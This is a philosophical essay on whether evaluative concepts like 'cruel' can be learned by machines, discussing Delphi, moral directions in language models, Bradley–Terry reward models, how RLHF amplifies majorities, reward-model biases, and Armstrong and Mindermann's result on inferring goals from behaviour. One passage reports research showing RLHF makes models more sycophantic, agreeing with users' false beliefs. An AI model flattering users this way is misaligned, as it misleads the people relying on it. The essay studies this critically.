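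Jade is an imperfect parallel to cruelty, because people can learn the word "jade" by learning to recognise two minerals, whereas cruelty seems to take endless forms. But the example is a problem for both sides. As Tsu wanted, it shows that people can use a word consistently even when the things it covers share no single deep similarity. It also shows that an outsider can learn such a word quite easily if those things fall into a manageable number of groups.

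### Whether values are shapeless in a special way

Väyrynen argues that shapelessness has little to do with values. The main reason for believing in it is what Kirchin calls outrunning, which means that someone who doesn't understand "cruel" cannot reliably tell whether a new act is cruel from the neutral features of earlier cruel acts alone. But the same would be true of any word whose extension we cannot capture without using the word itself, and Väyrynen thinks there are many such words. Philosophers have found it difficult to analyse even "horse" and "red" in independent terms, and "painful" seems no easier.

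Biologists also use categories of this kind. They classify the structures of organisms partly by their role in development, which can stay the same despite large molecular changes. Removing a gene may make no difference, because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may seriously disrupt development. We may therefore be unable to tell from a description of the molecules alone which structures belong together. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the everyday example of tin openers, which are physical objects, although physics has no way of grouping them.

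If Väyrynen is right, outrunning shows at most that cruelty cannot be reduced to anything we can specify without the concept of cruelty. Many naturalists, particularists and non-cognitivists could accept that. He draws an analogy with the philosophy of mind, where pains may have no physical similarity to one another even if each is a physical event.

McDowell could say that all concepts, not only evaluative ones, require immersion in a practice, since he holds that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire in training. Väyrynen replies that this position is highly controversial, and that most people who appeal to shapelessness show no sympathy for it.

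Väyrynen also argues that, within a fixed context, the things many evaluative words apply to share a property we can describe in neutral terms. An old redwood and an old bumblebee need not be the same age, but in a conversation about either kind, everything we correctly call old exceeds some age. Similarly, a context might count people as selfish if they prefer some happiness for themselves to ten units more happiness for others.

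This is a good point about a single context, but a learner still has to work out where the threshold lies in each new one. A millionaire and a pauper may probably keep different amounts for themselves without being selfish, and choosing each amount seems to require an evaluation. The learner therefore faces her original difficulty again when she sets the thresholds.

A learner may not have to share an evaluation to learn the word that expresses it. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen discusses Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic* who has contempt for justice but seems to be talking about the same thing as people who praise it. If so, someone can understand a thick concept without approving or disapproving as others do. McDowell's argument is compatible with this, because it requires only that the learner try to make sense of the concern of those who use the word.

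Engineers have used labelled examples to train networks to recognise horses in photographs, without first defining a horse. If "cruel" is shapeless only in the way that "horse" is, its shapelessness is no reason to think that a network could not learn it.

### What trained networks have learned

Training a network only adjusts its internal numbers, so it doesn't require anyone to define evaluative words. If a network could learn to apply these words to new cases, this would answer part of Garfield's objection, because a finite mechanism would have learned from examples a pattern that nobody can state.

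In October 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, an early and much-discussed attempt. They trained an existing language model further on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. They reported that human judges accepted up to 92.1% of its answers about situations held back from training, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model without this extra training. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. These verdicts change with context much as Kirchin's verdicts about chocolate do.

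Members of the public who tried Delphi online soon found serious failures. It rated committing genocide as acceptable if this made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Zeerak Talat and colleagues, who audited the model, criticised the whole attempt to automate moral judgement. They objected, among other things, that Delphi used data on what some people happened to think to give users verdicts on what was right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues published a revised account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, by which time there were far more capable models.

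The accuracy figure and the failures involve different kinds of new case. The held-back situations came from the same collections as the training examples, so they were only modestly new. The question about genocide combined an atrocity with a phrase that usually accompanies something good, which people seldom do. Delphi had probably learned, in part, which words tend to go with approval in people's writing, and in cases like this one those words are a poor guide to whether the act is wrong.

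Later research examined the internal workings of language models as well as their answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that had only been pretrained, and a version of each that its developers had trained further to follow instructions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

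Yu and colleagues gave the models short scenarios about each moral concern and about social conventions, and recorded the models' internal activity. To find what was distinctive about care, for example, they subtracted the average activity for a contrasting set of scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without the labels, and measured how far each post's activity lay along each direction.

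The researchers found that the models distinguished the five concerns in line with people's judgements. The distinctions arose in pretraining, and later training changed them selectively. When the researchers added the direction for one concern to a model's activity as it ran, its answers to questions about that concern shifted predictably. So the model used the distinction in answering, rather than only encoding it in a way an observer could detect.

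Because Yu and colleagues chose the five categories in advance, their results do not show that these are the models' most basic moral distinctions. The scenarios also differ in subject matter, so a direction for authority might partly respond to mentions of bosses and parents. The tests with Reddit posts and with altered activity make it less likely that subject matter fully explains the results.

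### Whether success on text counts against shapelessness

McDowell's outsider has only neutral descriptions of what people do, whereas a language model is trained on novels whose characters accuse one another of cruelty, as well as apologies, advice columns and arguments about who deserved what. The model resembles a foreigner who has never visited a country but has read everything its people have written about themselves. If she learned to use their word for piety, this would not show that pious acts share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms, because she could have learned their way of seeing things from the books.

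The results of Yu and colleagues are therefore compatible with shapelessness, but they challenge McDowell's further claim that competence with a concept depends on sharing a form of life, which includes people's interests, feelings, sense of humour and sense of what is outrageous. A language model was not brought up in such a form of life. If it applies evaluative words well to new cases, either written records convey enough of that form of life, or competence requires sharing less of it than McDowell supposed.

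Someone who rejects shapelessness could argue that a computer receives only strings of characters, which we can describe neutrally, and produces a verdict by arithmetic. So where a model succeeds, a finite and wholly neutral procedure sorts descriptions of acts much as people do. One could call that procedure a neutral shape, though a very complicated one.

A defender of shapelessness has two answers. The first is that the procedure sorts descriptions of acts rather than the acts themselves, and the people who wrote the descriptions had already decided which details to mention. "He forgot to invite her" singles out one omission from everything else the man failed to do that day. The second is that a procedure made up of billions of numbers need not identify a real similarity among the cases any more than a list of them does. This answer is weaker because the procedure also judges new cases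 correctly, which a list cannot do. It must therefore have captured some regularity, even if nobody can explain in neutral terms why the cases belong together.

A cleaner experiment would put a system that had never read evaluative language in the outsider's position. Researchers would give it neutral records of movements, injuries and times, mark some of the acts as cruel, and test whether it could identify unfamiliar kinds of cruelty. If it succeeded, this would be strong evidence that cruel acts share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms, at least for the range of cases tested. If it failed, it might only have needed more examples. The experiment would be hard to set up, because ordinary words such as "murder", "gossip" and "help" already carry evaluations, and a record without such words might leave out what a person would need to judge the case.

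### Why undefinable does not mean unlearnable

Defining a concept in neutral terms is a different problem from learning it from examples. The first depends on how the concept's vocabulary relates to the neutral one, while the second depends on the system, the examples and what the system already tends to treat as similar. A telephone directory consists entirely of neutral facts, but someone who memorises half of it still cannot predict the numbers in the other half. Small children learn the concept "horse" from a few examples, although philosophers struggle to define it.

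In his third step, McDowell infers from the lack of a neutral grouping that an outsider could not apply the concept to new cases. This holds only for a learner who has only neutral descriptions and no tendency to group cases as insiders do. A language model has much more than neutral descriptions, and pretraining seems to give it some of the insiders' tendencies. One can therefore agree with McDowell that nobody can define "cruel" in neutral terms, and with Raz that nobody can identify a practice in value-free terms, and still expect a machine to learn to apply "cruel" to new cases.

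Without a neutral definition of an evaluative word, developers have no independent specification for checking what the machine has learned. They have to compare its verdicts with those of people who already use the word, and those people may be wrong.

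## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

Developers have no neutral definition of good advice to program into a language model, so they often show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual reason, given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally.

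### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater chooses answer a over answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this formula is the binary logit model economists use to study choices.

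Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose that a share p of raters choose a over b, and call the gap between the two scores d. Training then tries to reduce the average loss:

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the raters' choices.

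Suppose Oken's physicians had compared an answer advising them to conceal a cancer diagnosis with one advising them to tell the patient, and 90% had chosen concealment. The odds would be 9 to 1, so the best-fitting gap in reward would be ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of concealment. If 97% of another group chose telling, as in the 1977 survey, the gap would be about 3.5 in favour of telling.

The calculation leaves out the raters' reasons. A physician who has watched patients despair and one who is copying his head of department supply the same data if they choose the same answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters judge under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture. A rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong.

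In practice, a reward model is a network that computes the score from the text of the question and the answer, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. But each comparison also affects the scores of many other answers, and the gaps between fitted scores only approximate the log-odds.

### How optimisation enlarges a majority

Developers next train the language model to give answers that score highly. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so training tries to maximise:

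average score − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

A policy is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one policy differs from another, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. (Some authors write β for the inverse of this penalty.) The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two answers, this means:

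new odds = starting odds × e^(d/β)

Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to advise concealment or disclosure. Since e^d is 9, the new odds of concealment are 9^(1/β).

| Penalty β | Odds of advising concealment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 6,561 to 1 | 99.98% |

At β = 0.5, the model would recommend telling the patient in roughly one conversation out of 82, although one physician in ten preferred that advice. Real training only approximates the best policy, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

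The starting policy matters too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that even at β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' proportions only if it gave both answers equally often before this training. If it had advised concealment 20% of the time before, it would do so 69% of the time after training at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5. A model that almost always advised doctors to tell patients the truth after pretraining would change much less with the same training.

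Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse this effect. They study sycophancy, which they treat as agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters tend to favour agreement, the reward model scores it too highly, and training makes the language model agree more often. In their experiments, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

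They also analyse a simpler method, in which the model drafts several answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the model is at first equally likely to advise concealment or disclosure, and drafts seven answers, it will advise concealment unless all seven drafts advise disclosure. It therefore advises concealment 99.2% of the time. Because only the order of the scores matters, a 51% majority among the physicians would have had the same effect as a 90% majority.

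### What more raters can correct

Hiring more raters corrects some mistakes but not others. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and 101 raters each have a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of one another. On average 60.6 will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is roughly two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. But if each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

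| Number of judges | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Even when judges are independent, adding more of them only reduces the effect of who happened to be asked. It doesn't correct an error that most judges make in the same direction. This is also true of a reward model, although it fits log-odds rather than simply counting majorities. If 90% of physicians wrongly believe that the truth harms patients, asking ten times as many gives a more precise estimate of the log-odds that a physician holds this belief, which are about 2.2.

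Raters can share errors even when they don't share the beliefs that would explain them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that distressing or exhausting work may shift what raters reward. If each rater's mood varies independently around a stable judgement, averaging largely cancels the variations. But averaging won't remove a shift in the same direction among most raters, caused by their working conditions, and checking whether raters agree won't reveal it. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but presents no data.

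The arithmetic also assumes that there is a correct answer. Some of Oken's physicians may have made no factual mistake but cared less about candour, and counting choices cannot distinguish them from physicians who got the facts wrong.

### A ranking that no rater holds

When raters disagree, the fitted scores may not represent any rater's view. Suppose raters compare three policies for a patient with cancer: A is to conceal the diagnosis, B is to tell him if he asks, and C is to tell him whether or not he asks. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair.

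No set of scores can reproduce these choices exactly. Everyone chooses B over C, which requires an enormous gap between their scores. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so it would also be enormous, but only 60% of raters choose A over C. The best compromise, with C set at 0, gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

| Comparison | Raters choosing the first option | Share predicted by the best-fitting scores |
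|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The scores rank the policies B, A, C, although no rater ranks them in that order. They also imply that most raters would choose B over A, but most chose A.

This happens because the scores follow each option's average success. A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and against C, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. C averages 20%. Ranking options by this average is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

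Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training always ranks options by their average actual success, given unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and a separate score for every option. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's average predicted success equals its average actual success, which extends the condition σ(d) = p to more than two options. An option's average predicted success rises with its score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average actual success.

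Siththaranjan and colleagues study what they call "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal. The researchers also built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. It detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in data that combined ratings for both.

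B has some merit in the medical example. No rater puts it last, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour options that many people find acceptable over options that divide them. However, A beats each of the others in a direct vote, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to pick such a winner among the known faults of Borda's rule.

Small technical decisions can change the outcome. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. This amounts to ranking options by how many pairwise votes they win, which would put A first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that reweighting the training loss can also make the scores agree with majority preferences.

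The result also depends on which options developers include. If they never offered C, A would win. A would also win if they added three paraphrases of it and raters chose at random between any two versions of A, because each version would then average 54% and B 52%. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour concealment pretended to rank B last, A would come first with an average of 60%, followed by C with 50% and B with 40%.

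When the participants disagree, a system trained this way may reach a verdict that none of them gave, because its verdict depends partly on the developers' procedure.

### Scores and headcounts

Raz, writing about vagueness, remarked that a value concept cannot be read off a "statistical headcount" of people's behaviour. The best-fitting gap between a reward model's scores for two answers is almost literally such a headcount, because it depends only on how many raters chose each answer.

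A headcount doesn't show what kind of disagreement there is. If half the raters choose each of two answers, the gap between the answers' scores is zero. This may be because every rater found the answers equally good and picked one at random, or because two camps hold opposite and confident views, one of which is wrong. On Raz's account, the practice may also leave the matter open, so that both camps are right. The gap is zero in all three cases, even though they call for different advice.

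Scores also make every pair of answers comparable. Raz thinks works of different kinds are often incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone who cannot rank a fine Byzantine church against a fine Gothic one need not change her mind if the Gothic church gets slightly better windows. But if two churches have equal scores, any improvement to one puts it ahead.

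Still, Raz's remark leaves open the possibility that a reward model can learn more than the count. A network that generalises from comparisons may find a pattern that fits most of the choices but departs from the majority on a few pairs. Raz rules out treating the count as the final authority on the value. A theorist like Raz would choose between rival accounts of the value by asking which best explains why the practice is worthwhile, whereas training produces whichever pattern lowers the loss most easily.

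### What non-reductive accounts predict

Non-reductive accounts hold that we can explain evaluative concepts only by using other evaluative concepts. We can't infer from this what a particular network will learn without an assumption about the features it uses. Suppose that a reward model has mainly learned surface features, such as length, a confident tone or polite vocabulary. It should then predict choices well on familiar cases, where those features usually accompany good answers, and fail on cases where they don't. If evaluative concepts are shapeless, correcting for one such feature after another may never solve the problem, because there may be no complete non-evaluative description of a good answer.

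A network that had learned more during pretraining about how people evaluate things might do better, and a non-reductive account allows for this. Failure would also be rather weak evidence for the account, because someone who thinks that goodness is identical with a complicated natural property would equally expect a network to fail if it had learned only to reward length.

### What reward models turn out to score

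The clearest evidence of such failures comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which examined ten openly available reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. The researchers used each model to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that the model treats as a unit. There were about 128,000 possible answers for some models and 256,000 for others.

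The models disagreed considerably, even when they came from the same developer. One put "LOVE" near the top, while another put "freedom" first. Most models also gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, although frequency has nothing to do with greatness. After the researchers controlled for common words being more positive, the effect remained in five of the ten models for this question and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever. They suspect that it comes from pretraining. The models' rankings also depended partly on which language model each developer had started from.

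The scores for groups of people were more disturbing. One model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and close to stray fragments of computer code. Another placed "blacks" among words for killers and massacres. Christian and colleagues think that such words probably appear often in the answers that raters rejected, because people use them in hateful text, and that the models learned to penalise the words themselves. We would expect this if the models had learned a surface feature in place of a value. Raters who reject an insult are objecting to contempt for a group, but a network can fit their choices by marking down any mention of the group. The test shows that these associations exist, but it used one-word answers, which are very unlike the replies that reward models usually score, so it doesn't show how often the associations affect ordinary conversations.

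Two other studies used more ordinary answers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the text alone, all ten models scored below 0.74. Adding four features (the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the question) raised the best result to 0.84. Each feature had little effect alone, but their interactions mattered, so no single feature explains the raters' choices. Length is a neutral description of an answer, but calling an answer toxic already evaluates it.

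Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found even less sign that raters simply reward length. In one large collection of comparisons, raters chose the answer with more words only 50.8% of the time. The researchers represented each answer by the internal activity of an existing reward model and looked for one direction in that activity that would predict everyone's choices. It predicted 63% of choices correctly in one dataset and 71% in another. These figures are better than they may sound, because where raters split 60 to 40, the same guess for every rater can be right at most 60% of the time.

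The researchers also fitted an adjustment for each rater, but it did not improve the predictions. The same method recovered individual preferences that they had planted in artificial data. So either the raters differed less than one might expect, or they differed in ways that this method could not detect from a limited number of comparisons per person.

These results suggest that reward models learn some superficial patterns, but not only those. The models predict a fair share of ordinary choices, and response length alone does not explain their accuracy. But at least some have also learned associations that fail badly on unfamiliar cases.

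### Reward models built from named attributes

Some researchers try to make scores easier to understand by building them out of attributes with familiar names. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, trained a network to rate answers on ten of them: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Another part of the model sets a weight for each attribute, depending on the question, and the score is the weighted sum:

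r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Here c₁ might be an answer's helpfulness and w₁ the importance of helpfulness for that question. The attribute labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rather than from people. The reward model learned the attributes faster when the researchers requested the most informative labels first than when they chose labels at random, but its accuracy in predicting overall preferences stayed about the same.

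Most of the components of "better" here are themselves evaluative, so they don't reduce it to something measurable. An answer is helpful if it serves a person's needs well, and safe if it avoids harms that matter. Even "verbose" usually means that an answer has more words than it should. Dividing "better" this way explains one evaluative term by others, which Raz thinks is the only kind of explanation possible. The explanation is still useful to critics. If a reward model scores an answer about cancer highly for safety and poorly for honesty, a critic can see that the answer gives up honesty for safety and argue about how much weight each should have.

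An attribute's name also does not guarantee that a model is measuring what a reader would take the name to mean. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting examples of several concepts, then used each model's examples to find a direction for each concept. They compared the directions on a scale from 1, for the same direction, to −1, for opposite ones. The two directions for creativity scored 0.95, but the two for repetition scored −0.25, even though both sets of examples looked correct on inspection.

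A weighted sum also requires each attribute to count the same way whatever else is true of the answer. Suppose that a confident tone makes a true answer better and a false answer worse. Confidence would then need a positive weight for true answers and a negative weight for false ones, so no single weight for a given question could be right for both. We should expect such cases if an answer's merit, like that of Raz's romantic comedies, lies partly in how its qualities combine. Developers could add an eleventh attribute, such as justified confidence, but they would need labels from a judge who can tell when confidence is justified.

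## Telling a practice's mistakes from its standards

To correct a practice, a system has to distinguish which of the conduct it learned from meets the practice's standards and which falls short. Even a complete record of what people did would not show it which was which. A judge who can tell justified confidence from bluster has this kind of knowledge, because besides knowing how confidently people speak, she knows which of them are falling short of a standard.

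### Why one record fits many rules

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She then adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her earlier sums all fit both functions, so they cannot show that she ought to answer 125 rather than 5.

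One could reply that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, a theory that defines her meaning by her dispositions would imply that she means some function other than addition and computes it correctly. We can call those answers mistakes only if we already know that she means addition.

The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein relies on other people. A teacher credits a pupil with understanding addition when her answers agree with his often enough. Kripke denied that this makes the community's answers correct by definition, but his account makes it hard to see what it would mean for most of a community to be wrong, which is what a critic of a practice often needs to claim. McDowell's argument that an outsider could not master a thick concept also draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, as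 Croom explains.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom makes a related objection to the view that following a norm is just conforming to a regularity. Any finite record fits many regularities. Suppose the doctors in a hospital have never told a patient that he had cancer, and all the cancers they kept from patients were incurable. A doctor now tells a patient about a skin cancer that a surgeon can easily remove. This breaks the pattern of never mentioning cancer but fits the pattern of never mentioning an incurable disease. The past record fits both patterns, so it doesn't show whether he made a mistake.

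Looking at how his colleagues react raises the same problem, Brandom points out, because reactions are conduct too. A record of reprimands also fits many regularities, and people sometimes reprimand one another wrongly. Brandom concludes that we need the distinction between correct and incorrect at every level of description and never reach one that consists only of regularities.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

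Computer scientists met a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Researchers who use it usually assume that people do whatever best serves their goals, apart from random slips. But people also err systematically, for example by not planning far ahead, so a learner has to infer their goals and their errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the same behaviour fits different combinations of goals and errors, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right one.

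They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π gives the action that she takes in each situation. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how well it serves her goals. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if:

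p(R) = π

The argument then has five steps:

1. Any reward function can explain any policy. Whatever R we choose, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces π.
2. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the argument already gives the learner complete knowledge of π.
3. The learner might therefore prefer the simplest explanation, where the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can recover π from any pair that explains it by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than π.
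4. Some absurd pairs need only a few instructions more than π. In one, the planner always produces π and the reward is 0 for everything. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
5. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. If −p treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, but gives the person the opposite goal.

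Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, it would have to include the finding from one experiment that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this argument as a conjecture, not a theorem. The proofs assume a computer language in which the operations in steps 4 and 5 are short, since in a contrived language the reasonable explanation could be the shortest.

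Suppose a physician never tells patients that they have cancer. Each row of this table gives a possible reason for his silence, and a system trying to help him achieve his goal would act differently in each case.

| His goal | How he pursues it | Is his silence a mistake? | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| To spare patients distress | He judges correctly what distresses them | No | Keeping the diagnosis from them |
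| To inform patients | He avoids conversations that make him uncomfortable | Yes | Help with starting the conversation |
| None | He acts from habit | Neither | Nothing |
| To do exactly what he does | He succeeds every time | No | More of the same |
| To distress patients | He always does what would best serve the opposite goal | Yes | Distressing them |

Only the first two readings are plausible. The hospital could test them against each other by printing a leaflet that explains the diagnosis. A doctor who wanted to inform patients could hand it out without an awkward conversation, while one who wanted to spare them would not. But if he leaves the leaflets in a drawer, we can still keep the second reading, that he wants to inform patients, by supposing that he also dreads the questions they would ask afterwards, which may be true. Observation can refute a particular account of his errors,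 but another account can always reconcile the same goal with what he did.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is slightly misleading, because what a doctor values is a fact about him, not a claim about what he ought to do. It fits better when we ask whether his silence is a mistake, because a mistake is a failure to meet some standard, and we can't infer that standard from his conduct alone.

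The usual formula for reward models avoids the problem by assuming that raters choose the better answer more often than not. The opposite assumption would fit the choices of Oken's physicians equally well, but the gap of 2.2 would then favour telling the patient. Nobody would assume that raters in general choose the worse answer more often than not, but a critic who thinks nine in ten of those physicians were wrong is assuming it about them on this question.

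### Ways around the result

The result about simplicity is weaker than it may seem. Human behaviour is so complicated that the shortest description of it might already mention people's goals and biases. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would need a few extra instructions on top of that description. If each extra binary digit halves an explanation's initial probability, ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. But such small differences depend on the computer language, and nothing guarantees that they would favour the explanation in which a doctor wants to spare his patients distress over the mirror-image one in which he wants to cause it.

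Most later work relies on stronger assumptions about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. One assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning roughly that her average results come to match those of the best fixed strategy she could have followed. Her behaviour then shows which action she prefers in each situation but not, in general, how she ranks the others. If a doctor prefers silence, for example, we would not learn whether he would rather tell the patient's family or lie to the patient.

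The same paper shows that we can estimate her whole reward function if she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that her chance of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. The error depends on how often she has been in each situation. According to the paper, this assumption disregards the limits of human thought, because she would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that a learner assume people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and attention. The learner would then discount hasty errors and give more weight to choices that people made after long deliberation. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. Even if it worked, it might not help a critic of the physicians, because many physicians had presumably thought about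 disclosure for years and still preferred silence.

Errors can also be informative. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that correctly models people's irrationality can learn more about their goals because of it, while one that wrongly assumes rationality can do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. A doctor who hurries past the beds of patients who might ask questions may be showing that he thinks he owes them an answer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores whether a learner could infer people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt of this kind, in which the planner starts out nearly rational and adapts to fit an agent that errs systematically. The starting point is itself an assumption about people, though a fairly mild one.

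### Corrections, reasons and other evidence

Physicians tell patients or keep quiet. They and their patients also respond to what other people do, and many of these responses are evidence of a standard.

| Evidence | Example | What it suggests | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A senior doctor tells a student not to say "cancer" on the ward | The student departed from what the senior doctor expects | The senior doctor may be enforcing a personal habit |
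| Reason | "The truth would take away her hope" | What the norm is for, and so where it should not apply | People may give a respectable reason for what they do out of discomfort |
| Apology | A doctor tells a patient that he should have been honest with her | He regards his own conduct as a failure | He may only want to avoid a complaint |
| Sanction | Colleagues stop referring patients to a doctor | They object to something he did | It often doesn't identify the offence |
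| Appeal | A patient complains to a medical board, which rules on the case | Which of two conflicting standards takes priority | Patients who never learn the truth cannot complain |
| Revised code | A profession adds a duty of honesty | What the profession now officially requires | It may be a new standard or a late admission of an old failure |

An apology from the silent physician would be the best evidence for choosing between the two plausible readings of his silence, because he has little to apologise for if he thinks it is a kindness. We could also test his reasons by asking whether he would conceal the diagnosis from a patient who plainly wanted to know it. The American Medical Association's belated mention of honesty in 1980 is weaker evidence, because doctors may have always valued candour and failed to practise it, or may have only recently come to value it.

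Formally, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all of this evidence. Apologising and giving reasons are actions too, so they are part of the policy, and one could always suppose that the doctor says the opposite of what he believes. An apology is evidence of a standard only if we assume that people who apologise usually think they did wrong. But this assumption is much weaker than the assumption that people pursue their goals efficiently, and nearly everyone already makes it.

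### How much of this evidence reaches a written record

If Raz is right that people pass on implicit knowledge through personal contact, a written record will lack some of this evidence. Codes and rulings are written from the start, and novels and memoirs describe reproaches and apologies at length. But everyday corrections, such as a frown at a student who says "cancer" too loudly, are much less likely to be written down.

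Even people who witness a sanction often can't tell what it was for. Wynn, Satija and colleagues note in *Reading the Room* (2026) that people commonly enforce norms by silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the broken rule. Online communities often remove posts without explaining why. A record of such sanctions would show that someone had given offence, but not how.

Written rules have a different weakness. Raz says that brief statements of a value, such as the statement that freedom is being allowed to act as one sees fit, are useful because we have the background knowledge to read them correctly. He thinks that relying on abstract formulas without this context leads to one of the most pernicious forms of fanaticism. For example, a system that knew only a rule to be honest might insist on telling a patient their prognosis when they had asked not to hear it.

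A language model is in a better position than this, because its training text includes much of the background that a single code leaves out. But personal contact also lets a learner try something and see how people react, which no fixed body of text allows.

### An experiment with invented norms

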